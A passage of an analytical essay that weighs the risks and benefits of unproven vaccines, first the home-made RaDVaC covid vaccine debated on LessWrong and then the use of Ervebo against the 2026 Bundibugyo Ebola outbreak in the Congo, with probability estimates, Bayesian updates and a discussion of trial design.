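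The infection risk also has to exclude the weeks before the vaccine could work. Wentworth planned three weekly doses and a blood test two weeks after the third, so he could hardly count on protection for the first four weeks. If a 5% risk is spread evenly over four months, about 3.8% falls after those weeks, which is still above 2.5%. But proven vaccines became available to the general public in his area in early April, which left about five weeks of possible protection. The infection risk over those five weeks was 1.5%, which is too low even on this reader's favourable figures. Nobody could have been sure of the April date in February, but a person who thought an early date likely should have used a lower infection risk.

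DirectedEvolution had also worked out a longer formula with a friend who had a biology degree. It multiplied the chance that the vaccine works, its effectiveness, the chance of catching covid and the "chance you'll fail in your execution". The last term should be the chance of succeeding. As written, the formula keeps 20% of the benefit instead of 80% for someone with a 20% chance of preparing the vaccine badly, and shows no benefit for someone certain to prepare it correctly.

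The formula rightly counted the benefit to people whom the user might otherwise infect, but it contained a similar mistake in calculating that benefit. The benefit depends on the chance of passing the virus to a particular person, multiplied by the chance that this person would otherwise have escaped it. The readers multiplied the chance of passing it on by the chance that the other person would have caught it anyway, then subtracted the result from 1. If those chances are 20% and 10%, the correct figure is 18%, but the formula gives 98%.

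### How likely it was to work

Jacob Steinhardt, another of johnswentworth's readers, asked a biologist he knew and then estimated a 10% chance that the vaccine worked at all and a 4% chance that it would work for a given LessWrong user. The lower figure allows for mistakes in preparation and for people whose immune systems do not respond. He put the chance of an adverse reaction at 3%. A reader called Dentin had asked a different expert, who thought the vaccine was between 50% and 90% likely to be effective, with practically no risk of serious complications.

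Each reader had chosen an expert they already trusted, and neither named the expert. Dentin had also just ordered the materials. Steinhardt then asked a second friend, who was also sceptical despite being interested in do-it-yourself biology. On the forum, 41 readers gave a probability that the vaccine would protect most people who took it. Their answers ranged from 1% to 65%, with a median of 25%. Wentworth entered 50%.

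Much of the argument was about whether the 33.4% approval rate applied. Critics pointed out that a vaccine entering phase 1 has normally passed laboratory and animal tests, which this one had not. Sarah Constantin, whose work included evaluating biomedical research, had looked for studies in which any of RaDVaC's protein pieces stopped the virus from infecting cells, and found none. Some readers correctly replied that the pieces were meant to make the body produce antibodies that would stop the virus, not to stop it themselves, but nobody had published a test of those antibodies either. Dentin added that the designers preferred pieces that antibodies from recovered patients had recognised. Another reader answered that the design document described the best kinds of evidence without showing that each piece had such evidence.

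Wentworth argued that designing a vaccine is now easy enough for an untested design to have a better than even chance of working. He thought the record of past trials looks too pessimistic because the hardest diseases attract the most attempts. The data support this only modestly, since leaving out HIV raises the success rate for company vaccines slightly. The quick success of several covid vaccines is better evidence that this virus was an easy target, but it is less informative about a vaccine made of short protein pieces.

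George Siber, a former head of vaccines at the drug company Wyeth, told Estep that such pieces often produce no immune response and that a nasal dose might be too weak, according to BioSpace's *Scientists Take Do-It-Yourself, Untested COVID-19 Vaccine*. Nasal delivery was still a serious idea. PLOS Blogs' *A Bumper Month of Clinical Trial News (NextGen Covid Vax Update)* (2026) counts 36 covid vaccines given through the nose or other moist linings of the body that had reached clinical trials by May 2026.

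One of the few pieces of human data came from a member of RaDVaC, who said that a small group had tested themselves and four had shown an antibody response. The group did not consider the data credible. Wentworth guessed that at most ten people had been tested, which would make the response rate at least 40%, but if 20 had been tested, the rate would be only 20%. An antibody response also does not necessarily mean protection.

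Dividing 33.4% by 5 to 14, to allow for designs that never reach phase 1, gives a 2% to 7% chance of approval. The chance that the vaccine works should be somewhat higher, so Steinhardt's 10% is easier to defend than the 50% to 90% from Dentin's expert.

### How likely it was to do harm

David Manheim, the most worried of the readers who explained their reasons, gave a 75% chance that more than 1% of users would have serious side effects, compared with a median forecast of 10% and Wentworth's 5%. These figures can't be used as H, because the question on Wentworth's post counted anything worse than a stuffy nose for a day as serious, including a two-day headache.

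Manheim argued from base rates that most new drugs do not pass phase 1 safety tests. That is too pessimistic for vaccines, because the approval rates that Lo and colleagues found imply that about 86% of company vaccines pass phase 1. Manheim's other arguments were better: amateurs make mistakes that professionals would catch, many important side effects are rare, and nobody was tracking the users.

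Wentworth replied that people breathe in pieces of protein from dust and flowers every day without harm. Manheim agreed that a nasal vaccine was much safer than an injected one, but noted that people normally encounter only a tiny share of possible proteins. Another reader pointed out that this vaccine, unlike dust, contained an ingredient meant to provoke the immune system, which might make an otherwise harmless protein a problem.

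In a letter to *Science*, *Transparency is key to ethical vaccine research*, Estep and Church (2020) wrote that over one hundred people had contributed to a short-term safety record for RaDVaC's vaccine, and that the record was much like that of comparable nasal vaccines in earlier trials. By the rule of three, a hundred users without a serious reaction would exclude only rates above 3%, assuming that every user would have reported a reaction. The users had also taken different versions. If they had been spread evenly over nine versions, each would have had about eleven users, and a version that caused serious reactions in almost a quarter of people could, by chance, have caused none in those eleven.

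The table compares the estimates, assuming a 5% infection risk, a 1% chance of lasting harm from covid, and complete protection if the vaccine works. The last column gives the highest rate of equally bad harm from the vaccine at which taking it would still make sense.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of protection | Lasting harms prevented per million users | Highest acceptable rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
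| Steinhardt, for a given user | 4% | 20 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Steinhardt, for the design | 10% | 50 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Approval rate from phase 1 | 33.4% | 167 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Reading of the design document | 40% | 200 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Dentin's expert | 50% to 90% | 250 to 450 | 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 2,200 |

If the vaccine seriously harmed one user in 10,000, people would need at least a 20% chance of protection to accept it. At that rate of harm, Steinhardt would refuse and a reader who trusted any of the last three rows would accept, but only because they disagree about the chance that the vaccine works.

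But the rate of harm was much more uncertain than that. Steinhardt's 3% chance of an adverse reaction would be unimportant if he meant a day in bed. If the reactions were on average even 1/67 as bad as lasting harm from covid, though, they would cancel the benefit for someone who accepted the 90% estimate. The hundred uneventful uses ruled out only rates above about 3%, which is also about 67 times the highest rate in the table. Anyone who accepted the vaccine was therefore relying on the record of similar products and on their own ability to prepare it.

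Siber warned Estep about disease enhancement, and Estep and Church agreed that it was the kind of long-term risk that most worried scientists. They said they had designed their vaccine to reduce the danger, and had less confidence in the first commercial vaccines, whose makers had fixed the designs early in the pandemic. Their worry about the commercial vaccines was reasonable in 2020, but trials and wide use could test it. The home-made vaccine had about a hundred users, too few to test whether its design had reduced the risk.

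The danger of enhancement also matters more to people who doubt that the vaccine works. Suppose enhancement would quadruple the harm from an infection. A 1.3% chance of enhancement would then cancel the benefit of a 4% chance of protection, but it would take a 23% chance to cancel the benefit of a 70% chance of protection.

### The antibody tests

Wentworth and his girlfriend had both tested negative for covid antibodies before they began. In *RadVac Commercial Antibody Test Results*, posted on 26 February, he reported that they were still negative after five doses.

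This was weak evidence that the vaccine had failed. A nasal vaccine can produce antibodies in the lining of the nose and airways without producing many in the blood, and the laboratory had tested only blood. It had looked only for antibodies to the virus's spike protein, but the first three doses had contained only one piece of that protein because of a delivery delay. The nurse took the blood a day after the fifth dose, too soon for the last two doses to have had much effect. RaDVaC's own members had apparently never got a positive result from a commercial test.

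Wentworth recalled having given the vaccine a 75% chance of working, and a 25% chance that even the complete version would produce a positive test in most people. If only a working vaccine could turn the test positive, these figures imply that a working vaccine would do so one time in three, and so would give a negative result two times in three. A useless vaccine would almost always give a negative result. Bayes' rule then gives:

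odds after the test = 3 × 2/3 = 2

That is a 67% chance of working, in line with the 60% to 70% he reported. But the missing pieces made a positive result less likely than he had assumed. If a working vaccine had only a one-in-ten chance of a positive result, his estimate should have fallen only to 73%. Manheim, who was far less hopeful about the vaccine, also thought Wentworth had lowered his estimate too much. Even with the larger adjustment, someone who began at 10% would have dropped only to 7%, so the two sides would still have been far apart after the test.

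He then raised his estimate to about 70% because his nose had been congested for a day or two after recent doses. In *Another RadVac Testing Update*, on 23 March, he described nine home tests for antibodies to the protein pieces. The results were too noisy to interpret, and samples that should have been negative often looked positive. He had also inhaled the protein pieces in plain water, without the vaccine's other ingredients, and become congested again. This raised his confidence to about 90%.

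Raising his estimate from 70% to 90% would be justified only if congestion were about four times as likely with a working vaccine as with a useless one. That ratio seems too high. Readers suggested that he might have become congested because he expected to, or because the particles irritated his nose. He had no reaction to water alone, but he knew what he was inhaling, and he doubted that a blind test would work because he could smell the difference. Even a real immune response to the pieces might not stop the whole virus. If congestion was one and a half times as likely with a working vaccine, his estimate should have risen to 78%.

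Wentworth caught covid in May 2022, about 15 months after the home-made vaccine and 13 months after a single dose of Johnson & Johnson's. In a review of his original post, he called it "ambiguous" how much the home-made vaccine had helped. An infection that late is almost no evidence of how well the home-made vaccine worked during the two months in early 2021 when it was his only protection, and any protection after that could have come from the Johnson & Johnson vaccine.

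### Reasons other than health

Wentworth made the vaccine only partly for health reasons. With a proven vaccine about four months away, he thought the price "only arguably worthwhile". He graded his own response to the pandemic a D, and says in his post that he wanted to get into the habit of acting on such opportunities, having noticed this one five months late. He was also curious whether something so useful could be so easy.

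These are legitimate reasons, but they should be counted separately because they do not depend on whether the vaccine works. A person learns as much from making a useless vaccine as from making a good one. If they would spend $1,000 on the project as a hobby, they can ignore the cost of the materials. If they would pay $1,000 more for the experience, and value their life at $10 million as the first reader did, they should be willing to accept an extra one-in-10,000 risk of death for it. Stating the risk this way makes it easier to notice when someone is treating enthusiasm for the project as evidence that the vaccine works.

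The freedom to see people again is different, because its risk depends heavily on the chance of protection. Wentworth told a reader that this was the main benefit missing from their calculation. Someone with a 90% chance of complete protection could increase their exposure tenfold and face the same average risk as before. But if the true chance were 10%, their risk would be nine times the original. For a young adult, that mistake could do more harm than the vaccine itself. Wentworth had planned to look for a positive antibody test, which would have been some safeguard if the test had been a good measure of protection.

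One reader, Dentin, had a better medical reason to accept. Dentin expected a high-risk event within a few months but no licensed vaccine until about August, and said the calculation favoured the home-made vaccine only because of this.

### Caplan's criticism

The bioethicist Arthur Caplan was one of RaDVaC's harshest critics. He told Times Higher Education that if its leaders believed in their vaccine, they should make it a public policy issue and not "a private kind of house party". He and Alison Bateman-House objected, in a reply to Estep and Church, that the group had no animal or safety trials, no independent review, and no plan to record all its users or follow them up. They also feared the project would make people who already distrusted covid vaccines more suspicious.

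In the letter that prompted this reply, Estep and Church had argued that keeping vaccine designs for a privileged few might damage trust more than sharing them. *The Bioethics of DIY Vaccine Projects*, an essay defending the group, adds that experimenting on oneself before experimenting on others has been an ethical standard for centuries. Neither side offered evidence about how the project had affected public trust. That effect matters to a health authority, but it has little bearing on whether the vaccine would benefit one person.

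Guerrini and colleagues warned that users who wrongly believe they are immune may infect those around them. They also noted that users might be unwilling or ineligible to join later trials.

Caplan's complaint about records matters to the users themselves. RaDVaC could have kept a list of them and asked each one about illness every month, without giving anyone a placebo. This would have made the claim of a hundred safe uses much more reliable, though it would not have shown whether the vaccine worked. A commenter on *RadVac Commercial Antibody Test Results* who had spoken to the group suspected that its members avoided anything resembling a trial because they feared legal trouble. If so, later users had less evidence about safety partly because the group feared breaking rules that are meant to make researchers collect it.

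## Worked case: an Ebola vaccine used against a different Ebola virus in 2026

Unlike the home-made covid vaccine, Ervebo has been given to hundreds of thousands of people, so doctors knew it was fairly safe. The 2026 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo has killed about half of the patients diagnosed. It is caused by Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the virus Ervebo was designed against (Ebola virus, formerly called Zaire virus), so doctors had little idea whether the vaccine would work.

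### The outbreak

Officials declared the outbreak on 15 May, but the virus had probably been spreading since at least early April. WHO had counted 5,794 confirmed cases by 26 August and 12,550 by 2 December, an average of about 480 new cases a week. By then the virus was in 69 health zones in eight provinces, according to a later WHO update, though over 90% of recent cases were in Ituri and Nord Kivu.

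Health workers were trying to trace infections amid fighting, displacement and a strike. They followed up 79% to 84% of known contacts each week, below the 95% target. Many infected people were not on their contact lists. IPS's *WHO Announces New Ebola Vaccine Guidelines for the DRC* (2026) reports that in early September most deaths still occurred outside treatment centres, among people nobody had identified as contacts.

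It is uncertain how deadly the virus is. Among Congolese patients with a recorded outcome, 64% have died, but deaths usually enter the records sooner than recoveries, which can inflate this figure. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, 2026) gives a fatality rate of 25% to 40% for the two earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks. Uganda's part of the 2026 outbreak ended in July with two deaths among 20 confirmed cases, or 10%, according to Langtree (2026), in *Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak Updates*. If the true rate were 25%, there would be two or fewer deaths among 20 patients about 9% of the time, so Uganda's lower rate may be due to chance, or Uganda may have found its patients earlier.

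### Animals and antibodies

Kuppalli, Lokudu and colleagues (2026) summarise the evidence in *Reconsidering the rVSVΔG-ZEBOV-GP vaccine during the 2026 Bundibugyo virus outbreak*, whose title uses Ervebo's technical name. In one experiment, researchers gave four macaques a single dose of Ervebo and then a lethal dose of Bundibugyo virus, and three survived. The rule of succession gives an average estimate of 67% for the survival rate, with a 95% chance that the true rate is between about 28% and 95%.

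Aletihad (2026), an Emirati newspaper, reports that WHO's experts considered a study in which three of four vaccinated monkeys survived, compared with one of four unvaccinated monkeys. If the vaccine had no effect, at least three of the four survivors would still be in the vaccinated group 24% of the time. Under the rule of succession, the best guess is that the vaccine halved the death rate, from 67% to 33%.

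The strength of this evidence depends on how many monkeys would have survived without the vaccine. Suppose 75% survive with a working vaccine. If 25% of unvaccinated monkeys survive, exactly three survivors among four vaccinated monkeys is nine times as likely with a working vaccine as with a useless one. If 50% of unvaccinated monkeys survive, that result is only 1.7 times as likely. Four control animals are too few to determine which survival rate is right. Kuppalli and colleagues add that other animal experiments have not consistently found protection.

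Ervebo makes people produce a few antibodies that attach to Bundibugyo virus. CIDRAP's *Existing vaccines induce antibody response against the Ebola virus* describes a study of 179 West Africans who had received one of two licensed Ebola vaccines. Three months after a dose of Ervebo, the antibody response to Bundibugyo virus was about eight times lower than to Zaire virus. A preprint cited by Kuppalli and colleagues covers 1,081 vaccinated people in the Congo. About half of those in Beni, in Nord Kivu, had antibodies that bound to the virus's surface protein, but the results in Mbandaka were very different.

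Nobody knows what level of antibodies protects people, so an eightfold drop might leave them well protected or hardly protected at all. Filovirus CORC (2026), an expert group that reviewed the data in June, thought that antibody binding was a better guide to protection than neutralisation for this vaccine, although neutralisation is usually the better guide. It also concluded that further trials to measure antibodies would be pointless, since laboratories already had samples from earlier trials.

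### Vaccinated people who caught the virus

Earlier vaccination campaigns had reached more than 300,000 people in the affected regions, so some patients in 2026 had already received Ervebo. By 24 June, the health ministry's database held more than 1,000 confirmed cases. Nine of these patients had reported a previous vaccination, and all nine survived. If the vaccine had no effect, the chance of all nine surviving would depend on how deadly the virus is.

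| Assumed death rate | Where the figure comes from | Chance that all nine survive |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Uganda, final count | 39% |
| 24% | 242 deaths among about 1,000 cases in the database | 8% |
| 40% | Upper figure from earlier outbreaks | 1% |
| 50% | Congo, to 2 December | 0.2% |

The 24% row is probably the fairest comparison because it uses the same database on the same date. The true figure was higher, because the row counts only deaths for which staff had recorded whether the patient was vaccinated, and some of the other patients were presumably still ill. But judging a June count by the December death rate would compare patients whose illness had run its course with some who were still ill.

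Kuppalli and colleagues also report a cluster at Mongbwalu General Referral Hospital, where eight health workers fell ill after treating a pregnant woman who needed surgery. The three who had been vaccinated survived, and the five who had not all died. If the vaccine had no effect and three of the eight were going to survive anyway, the chance that those three would be the vaccinated ones is 1 in 56. However, no laboratory confirmed that any of the eight had the virus, and the result is unpublished. People are also more likely to notice a cluster when its pattern is striking. If a useless vaccine were used in 20 clusters, each with eight patients, three of them vaccinated and three surviving, the chance that the survivors would be the vaccinated patients in at least one cluster is 30%.

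Errors in the records could produce the same pattern. Staff learned about vaccination mainly from interviews and case forms, and a patient who arrives dying may never answer the question. Suppose 20 vaccinated people caught the virus and ten of them died. If staff recorded the vaccination of nine of the ten survivors and none of the dead, the database would show nine vaccinated patients and no deaths among them. Staff did record a vaccination status for 242 of the patients who died, so they weren't just skipping the question, but relatives may have answered it without knowing about an injection five years earlier.

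The vaccinated patients may also have had better chances for other reasons. Past campaigns concentrated on health workers and contacts of Ebola patients. These people might recognise the symptoms and reach a hospital sooner, and a few may have had an earlier infection that left some immunity. On the other hand, protection may have faded in people vaccinated more than five years ago, which would make any benefit from the vaccine look smaller.

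All 12 of these vaccinated people had confirmed or probable disease, so their survival suggests at most that Ervebo makes the illness less deadly. The count of nine is little evidence of whether it prevents infection unless we know what share of people in the same places were vaccinated. If 1% were vaccinated, we would expect about ten of the first 1,000 patients to have had the vaccine even if it did nothing. If 3% were, we would expect about 30, and nine would be promising.

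A case-control study could answer this by comparing the share of Ebola patients who had been vaccinated with the share among similar people without Ebola. Filovirus CORC urged researchers to do one. In November an epidemiologist at Epicentre, MSF's research centre, said that its teams had seen fewer confirmed cases among people vaccinated before the outbreak, and signs of lower mortality. The full statement, in allAfrica's *'Attendre n'est pas une option', MSF appelle à élargir l'accès au vaccin* (2026), gives no figures for either observation.

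### What WHO, MSF and others recommended

On 28 May WHO (2026) advised against using Ervebo outside carefully designed research. Its experts called the evidence of protection against related viruses "limited and inconclusive". They also feared that using the vaccine could create a false sense of security and damage trust in Ebola vaccination. WHO had a practical reason too, according to the text of the recommendation published by the guideline database BIGG-REC. Researchers could test only a few vaccines at once during an outbreak, and WHO wanted to give priority to those that target Bundibugyo virus or all the Ebola viruses.

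This advice partly depended on how soon a better vaccine would be available. WHO's experts thought that one from Oxford University might be ready for an efficacy trial in two to three months, but it took six. They estimated that the vaccine they considered most promising, from the International AIDS Vaccine Initiative, would need seven to nine months. Someone who refused Ervebo in May because a better vaccine was due in August should have assumed a wait at least twice as long.

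Kuppalli and colleagues argued in July for offering Ervebo to health workers and other frontline staff while studying how well it worked. Household contacts could be offered it later. They wanted independent oversight, informed consent and safety monitoring, and for communities to be told plainly that any protection might be partial. They listed much the same dangers as WHO, including loss of public trust, but thought the possible benefit large enough to justify them. Four of the twelve authors work for MSF, so the charity's later appeal is not fully independent of their argument.

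They call this a "no-regret" approach and compare it to using moderately effective malaria vaccines. The comparison is weak because trials had measured those vaccines' efficacy before health services adopted them, whereas Ervebo's efficacy against Bundibugyo virus could be zero. A stronger argument is that Zaire virus circulates in the same region. Ervebo was 84% to 98% effective against Zaire virus in the 2018–20 outbreak, so a health worker would gain some lasting protection against it even if the vaccine did nothing against Bundibugyo virus in 2026.

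WHO moved some way towards them over the summer. On 31 July its vaccine panel reviewed new animal and laboratory data, and all but one member supported a phase 3 trial of Ervebo, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *WHO calls for Phase III Ervebo vaccine trial amid Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak*. WHO (2026) issued new guidance on 31 August. It still found the evidence insufficient and still limited the vaccine to research, but Peoples Gazette's *WHO restricts Ervebo vaccine use in Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) explains that "research" now included observational studies, in which researchers follow people who get the vaccine without randomisation. WHO would also accept off-label use in exceptional cases where research was not feasible, provided someone kept reliable records.

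The Congolese government had meanwhile asked for 500,000 doses from the international stockpile and received 70,000, of which 50,000 were for health and frontline workers and 20,000 for a trial. Vaccination of frontline workers in Bunia, the worst-hit city, began on 19 September under a compassionate-use programme. The Associated Press's *Congo begins Ebola vaccinations for health workers in the epicenter* (2026) reports that the campaign in Ituri and Nord Kivu aimed to reach 20,000 workers over six to nine months.

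MSF wanted to go further and called for an end to the rules that tie Ervebo to research protocols, in Epicentre's *Waiting Is Not an Option* (November 2026). It said frontline workers could get the vaccine only through cumbersome procedures, and patients' contacts generally only through a trial that would enrol a small fraction of them. MSF also pointed out that children under 12 might wait longest for a Bundibugyo vaccine, because researchers would still have to test it in their age group. Ervebo is already licensed from the age of one, and its possible benefit is larger for a young child than for an adult with the same exposure, because the child may wait longer for a Bundibugyo vaccine.

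WHO's vaccine advisers did not consider the existing data sufficient. Their chair, Anthony Scott, said in October that animal data were valuable but could not replace evidence from randomised trials (Europa Press, *La OMS insiste en que es necesaria más evidencia sobre las vacunas*, 2026). He was also worried by the number of deaths among children and young people.

### The trials

MSF and the health ministry launched a study in which they vaccinate frontline workers and examine whether Ervebo protects them. This gives the people most exposed early access to the vaccine. But unless workers are randomly assigned to vaccination, the vaccinated and unvaccinated may do different jobs or take different precautions, which could also affect who gets infected.

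The randomised evidence is supposed to come from the Tumaini trial, led by the Congo's national biomedical research institute and the University of Antwerp. CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, pays for much of it (CEPI, *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial*, 2026). MSF contributes money and staff, so its complaint about restrictions is not an objection to the trial.

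Tumaini is an adaptive platform trial, so researchers can add new vaccines to it without starting again. It recruits contacts of confirmed patients, much as the Guinea trial did. The first participant received a dose of Ervebo in Bunia on 26 October, according to Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026). That was 12 weeks after the panel recommended a trial, and doctors had confirmed nearly 6,000 more cases in the meantime. Finding a sponsor had been a problem. Filovirus CORC noted in June that WHO would no longer sponsor the trial experts had been preparing for these viruses.

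On 30 November Epicentre announced that Oxford's vaccine, ChAdOx1 BDBV, had been added to the Tumaini trial. It is the first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo virus to reach an efficacy trial. Doses of a second Bundibugyo vaccine, from Moderna, were already in the country. Ervebo was still being evaluated, and no efficacy result had been announced.

How soon a result arrives depends mainly on how many contacts the teams can find. In the delayed rings in Guinea, about 0.5% of eligible people fell ill from day 10 onwards. At that rate, there would be about 50 cases among 10,000 unprotected contacts and about 25 among 10,000 who received a vaccine that halves the risk. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference. With 1,000 in each group, there would be about five cases and two or three, a difference that chance could easily produce. Twenty thousand contacts would take about 250 rings of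 80 people, each formed around one case. The outbreak produces far more than 250 cases in a week, but teams cannot reach many of them safely.

The trial also has to measure the right outcome. If Ervebo makes the illness milder without preventing it, as the hospital cluster might suggest, researchers would find no benefit by comparing the number of cases and would have to compare deaths instead. In November, WHO's emergency committee called for faster trials without lowering scientific or ethical standards, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026).

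### The calculation for a health worker and for a resident

Consider two adults in Ituri who have never had Ervebo. One treats patients at a general hospital. The other lives in a town with some cases but avoids funerals and sick people. Both expect to wait about six months for a proven vaccine.

The resident's risk depends on the total number of cases, which would be about 12,500 at 480 a week for 26 weeks. If about ten million people live in the affected areas (a rough assumption), the average risk is one in 800, or about 0.13%. Someone with little exposure might face a quarter of that, or about 0.03%, with a plausible range from 0.005% to 0.2%.

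The worker's risk is harder to estimate. A contact in Guinea had about a 0.9% chance of developing Ebola during a single ring's follow-up, and a hospital worker may meet several infected patients in six months, some of them undiagnosed. A six-month risk of 1% to 10% seems reasonable, with 3% as a middle estimate. Good protective equipment would put a worker near the bottom of that range.

About 40% of company vaccines entering phase 1 succeed. Unlike them, Ervebo was designed for a different virus, so 20% is a fairer starting estimate of its chance of working. Suppose the monkey results double the odds, after allowing for the possibility that protection in monkeys does not carry over to people, and the reports of surviving patients raise them by another 30%. The odds then go from 0.25 to 0.65, a chance of about 40%. A sceptic who starts at 5% and doubles the odds ends up at about 10%, and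 an optimist could reach 70%.

The Guinea trial ruled out death rates from the vaccine above about one in 1,900, and the larger campaigns since then justify a lower estimate. If Ervebo killed 100 people per million, it would have killed about 30 of the 300,000 people vaccinated in the region, and doctors would probably have noticed. Emirates News Agency's *WHO recommends testing Ervebo vaccine against Ebola virus in DR Congo* (2026) reports that WHO had no safety concerns about giving it to contacts. The table uses 10 deaths per million as the middle estimate and 100 as the unfavourable one.

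| Quantity | Unfavourable | Middle | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection risk, worker | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Infection risk, resident | 0.005% | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| Chance of death if infected | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of working | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Efficacy if it works | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Deaths caused per million | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| **Net lives saved per million workers** | −25 | 2,390 | 28,000 |
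| **Net lives saved per million residents** | −100 | 14 | 560 |

The worker should accept the vaccine. Refusing is better only if all the inputs are close to their unfavourable values at once, and even then the difference is 25 deaths per million. With the other inputs at their middle values, accepting makes sense if the vaccine has more than about a 0.2% chance of working. If the vaccine kills 100 people per million, that threshold is 1.7%.

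For the resident, the answer depends on the inputs. At the middle values, accepting has an advantage of 14 lives per million, which is so small that a lost day's wages or a day of fever could outweigh it. Accepting and refusing break even if the vaccine has a 17% chance of working, so someone who believes the sceptic's estimate of 10% should refuse, while someone who believes 40% can accept. If the vaccine killed 100 people per million, the resident should refuse even if it were certain to work.

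Protection against Zaire virus could matter more to the resident than protection against Bundibugyo virus. Suppose the resident has a one-in-10,000 chance of catching Zaire virus before the vaccine wears off and a 50% chance of dying if infected, and the vaccine is 84% effective against it. The vaccine would then prevent 42 Zaire deaths per million, in addition to the 24 Bundibugyo deaths per million it prevents at the middle values. That benefit counts only if the resident could not get vaccinated in time once a Zaire outbreak began.

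A vaccine whose antibodies bind weakly to a related virus might make the disease worse, which is called disease enhancement. As with the nurse in the high-risk example, the disease is already so deadly that the probability of enhancement would have to be fairly high, at least 13% at the middle values, to cancel the benefit. The survival of the nine vaccinated patients is some evidence against severe enhancement, though the same doubts about the records apply.

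A contact of a patient usually has a simpler choice, because the trial is generally the only way to get the vaccine. If taking Ervebo is better than going without, joining the trial is better than refusing, even though it may mean being vaccinated later. Tumaini now also includes Oxford's vaccine, which targets the right virus but has a far shorter safety record than Ervebo. With a risk of infection this high, targeting the right virus probably matters more, which would make Oxford's the better one to hope for, but the success rates of past vaccines are too uncertain to be confident of that.

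### Disagreements about probabilities and about other people

WHO, MSF and Kuppalli's group disagree less about whether Ervebo works than their public statements suggest. The vaccine's chance of working would have to be below about 2% to change a health worker's decision, and WHO's panel is unlikely to have backed a large trial of a vaccine it thought had so little chance. The dispute over frontline workers is therefore mostly about whether vaccination should produce usable evidence, and what happens to public confidence if vaccination goes badly. An observational study with good records gives workers the vaccine and addresses much of WHO's concern.

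Healthcare workers may not be free to refuse the vaccine. A doctor in Bunia told the Associated Press, "We healthcare workers don't really have a choice," and added that an earlier vaccination had been mandatory. A favourable calculation gives a worker a reason to accept an unproven product, but an employer who makes it compulsory prevents workers from using their own estimates, or from refusing because of a medical condition that the averages leave out.

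The disagreement about ordinary residents is over whether the vaccine's chance of working is above 17%, how many people are likely to catch the virus and how rare fatal reactions are. A case-control study and better local infection figures would narrow it. Part of WHO's worry about false security is also about probabilities, since at the middle values a 25% rise in exposure would cancel the vaccine's average benefit to the person who takes it. The rest of that worry is about other people, because a vaccinated person with a mild infection may keep working and pass the virus on.

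Contacts are the hardest case, because the trial needs them and they also have much to gain from the vaccine. Suppose the 430,000 doses that the Congo requested and did not receive all went to contacts with a 0.5% risk of falling ill after the vaccine takes effect. At the middle values, the doses would save about 170 lives, not counting infections prevented in others. The same doses given to residents with little exposure would save about ten lives and cause about four deaths. At 480 cases a week and 80 contacts per case, giving all the doses to contacts would take about 11 weeks, if teams could find everyone.

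A control group of 10,000 contacts would lead to far fewer extra deaths, about four on the same figures. So the main harm from relying on a trial is to all the contacts outside it who go without a vaccine until it reports. MSF's proposal addresses that harm. But contacts who can get Ervebo freely may not agree to randomisation, and doctors would then be unable to tell whether Ervebo works or whether Oxford's vaccine works better. Open vaccination in districts that Tumaini cannot reach might avoid some of this conflict, though people would soon hear that a neighbouring district had different rules.

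WHO fears that using Ervebo could damage trust, and this could happen even if the vaccine worked. If 20,000 frontline workers each had a 3% risk of infection, and 40% of those infected died, 240 would die without a vaccine. If a vaccine prevented half of those deaths, 120 vaccinated workers would still die, and their colleagues might reasonably conclude that it had failed. Telling people beforehand that protection may be partial would help. But withholding the vaccine can also damage trust if staff watch colleagues die while doses sit in storage. Neither side has measured these effects, and they could easily be larger than the direct harm from the vaccine.

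Using the stockpile creates another conflict between patients now and patients later. Kuppalli and colleagues put its size at about 500,000 doses and concluded that supply was unlikely to be a major barrier. That is true for vaccinating 20,000 frontline workers, but the government requested about as many doses as the whole stockpile held. If that request were filled and an outbreak of Zaire virus began before the manufacturer replaced the doses, people there would go without a vaccine known to work against it.
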